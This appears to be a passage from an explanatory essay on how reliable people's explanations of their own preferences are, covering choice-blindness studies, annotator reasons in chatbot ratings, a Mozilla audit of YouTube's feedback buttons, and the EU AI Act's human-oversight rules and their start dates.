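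Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) describes the dispute that followed between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarised views on introspection. Ericsson and Simon held that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud while doing a task. In their view, reports become unreliable when researchers ask later, or ask for causes that people never attended to. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were giving a cause after the fact. For preference data, this suggests asking people what they notice while they compare two responses, instead of asking afterwards why they chose one.

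Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested people's explanations in cases where the experimenter knew something was wrong. Participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces in photographs. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect called choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were no less detailed, emotional or confident than explanations of real choices.

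Politeness could explain why some participants said nothing, but interviews afterwards suggested that they really had missed the swaps. The choice of faces may be a bigger factor. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* notes that an independent group had judged the faces in each pair equally attractive, so participants may have had little reason to care which one they received. The same researchers later swapped jams and teas that people had just tasted. Participants detected no more than a third of those swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours differed as much as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

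Choice blindness experiments show that people can invent fluent, confident reasons. They don't show how often people are wrong about choices they really made, because in every swapped trial people are explaining a choice they didn't make. The risk for preference models is that people will accept a false description of their tastes and then find reasons for it, much as people made excuses for random readings from a mood meter. A person's approval of an inference is therefore weaker evidence than an objection, since someone who objects has at least noticed a mismatch.

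In chatbot ratings, annotators' written explanations mentioned features linked to their choices more often than chance would predict, so the explanations were not simply made up. But when Chen and colleagues added people's reasons to a model that predicted their choices from features of the text, accuracy barely changed, going from 65.59% to 65.54%. The reasons may have been sincere and even correct, but too general to help predict which of two new responses someone would prefer.

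### Whether a complaint changes the recommendations

Someone who spots an error still needs a working control to correct it. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 audit by Ricks and McCrosky for the Mozilla Foundation, examined YouTube's feedback buttons using data from 22,722 volunteers. It included a randomised test of four buttons, which counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the user had already rejected. Engadget reports the share of unwanted recommendations that each button prevented.

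| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Of every 100 unwanted videos a user would otherwise have seen, 57 would still appear after the user pressed the most effective button, and 89 after the least effective. Some participants watched videos while logged out, or through a VPN, to keep those videos from influencing later recommendations.

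The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", was also the most specific. It identifies what should disappear, while "not interested" could mean that the user objects to the topic, the presenter or that one video. The percentages don't establish that this is why the buttons differed, because YouTube may have given some of them more weight.

The same ambiguity affects the audit's measure. A user who rejects a cookery video because the presenter is irritating may still want other cookery videos, but the audit could count those as unwanted. Recommendation systems also change often, so these figures from 2022 may not hold for YouTube's current buttons.

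A feed could instead list the topics it has inferred and let people delete the wrong ones. They could then reject "cookery" by name, without relying on YouTube to interpret a click. As with edits to a preference model, the deletion could still fail if later viewing outweighs it and the topic returns. An audit with the same basic design could test this control by assigning some people at random to use it, then counting how many videos on the deleted topic they still see. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants about how much control they felt they had. Their answers are useful but can't replace the count, because the videos may keep coming after the topic has gone from the list.

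### What EU law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act relies partly on people to catch errors in systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for decisions in areas such as hiring, education and credit (Annex III), and AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). An ordinary film recommender would not normally be included. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and stop it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply explanations like those in the used-car experiment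 without showing that they help people find mistakes. The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
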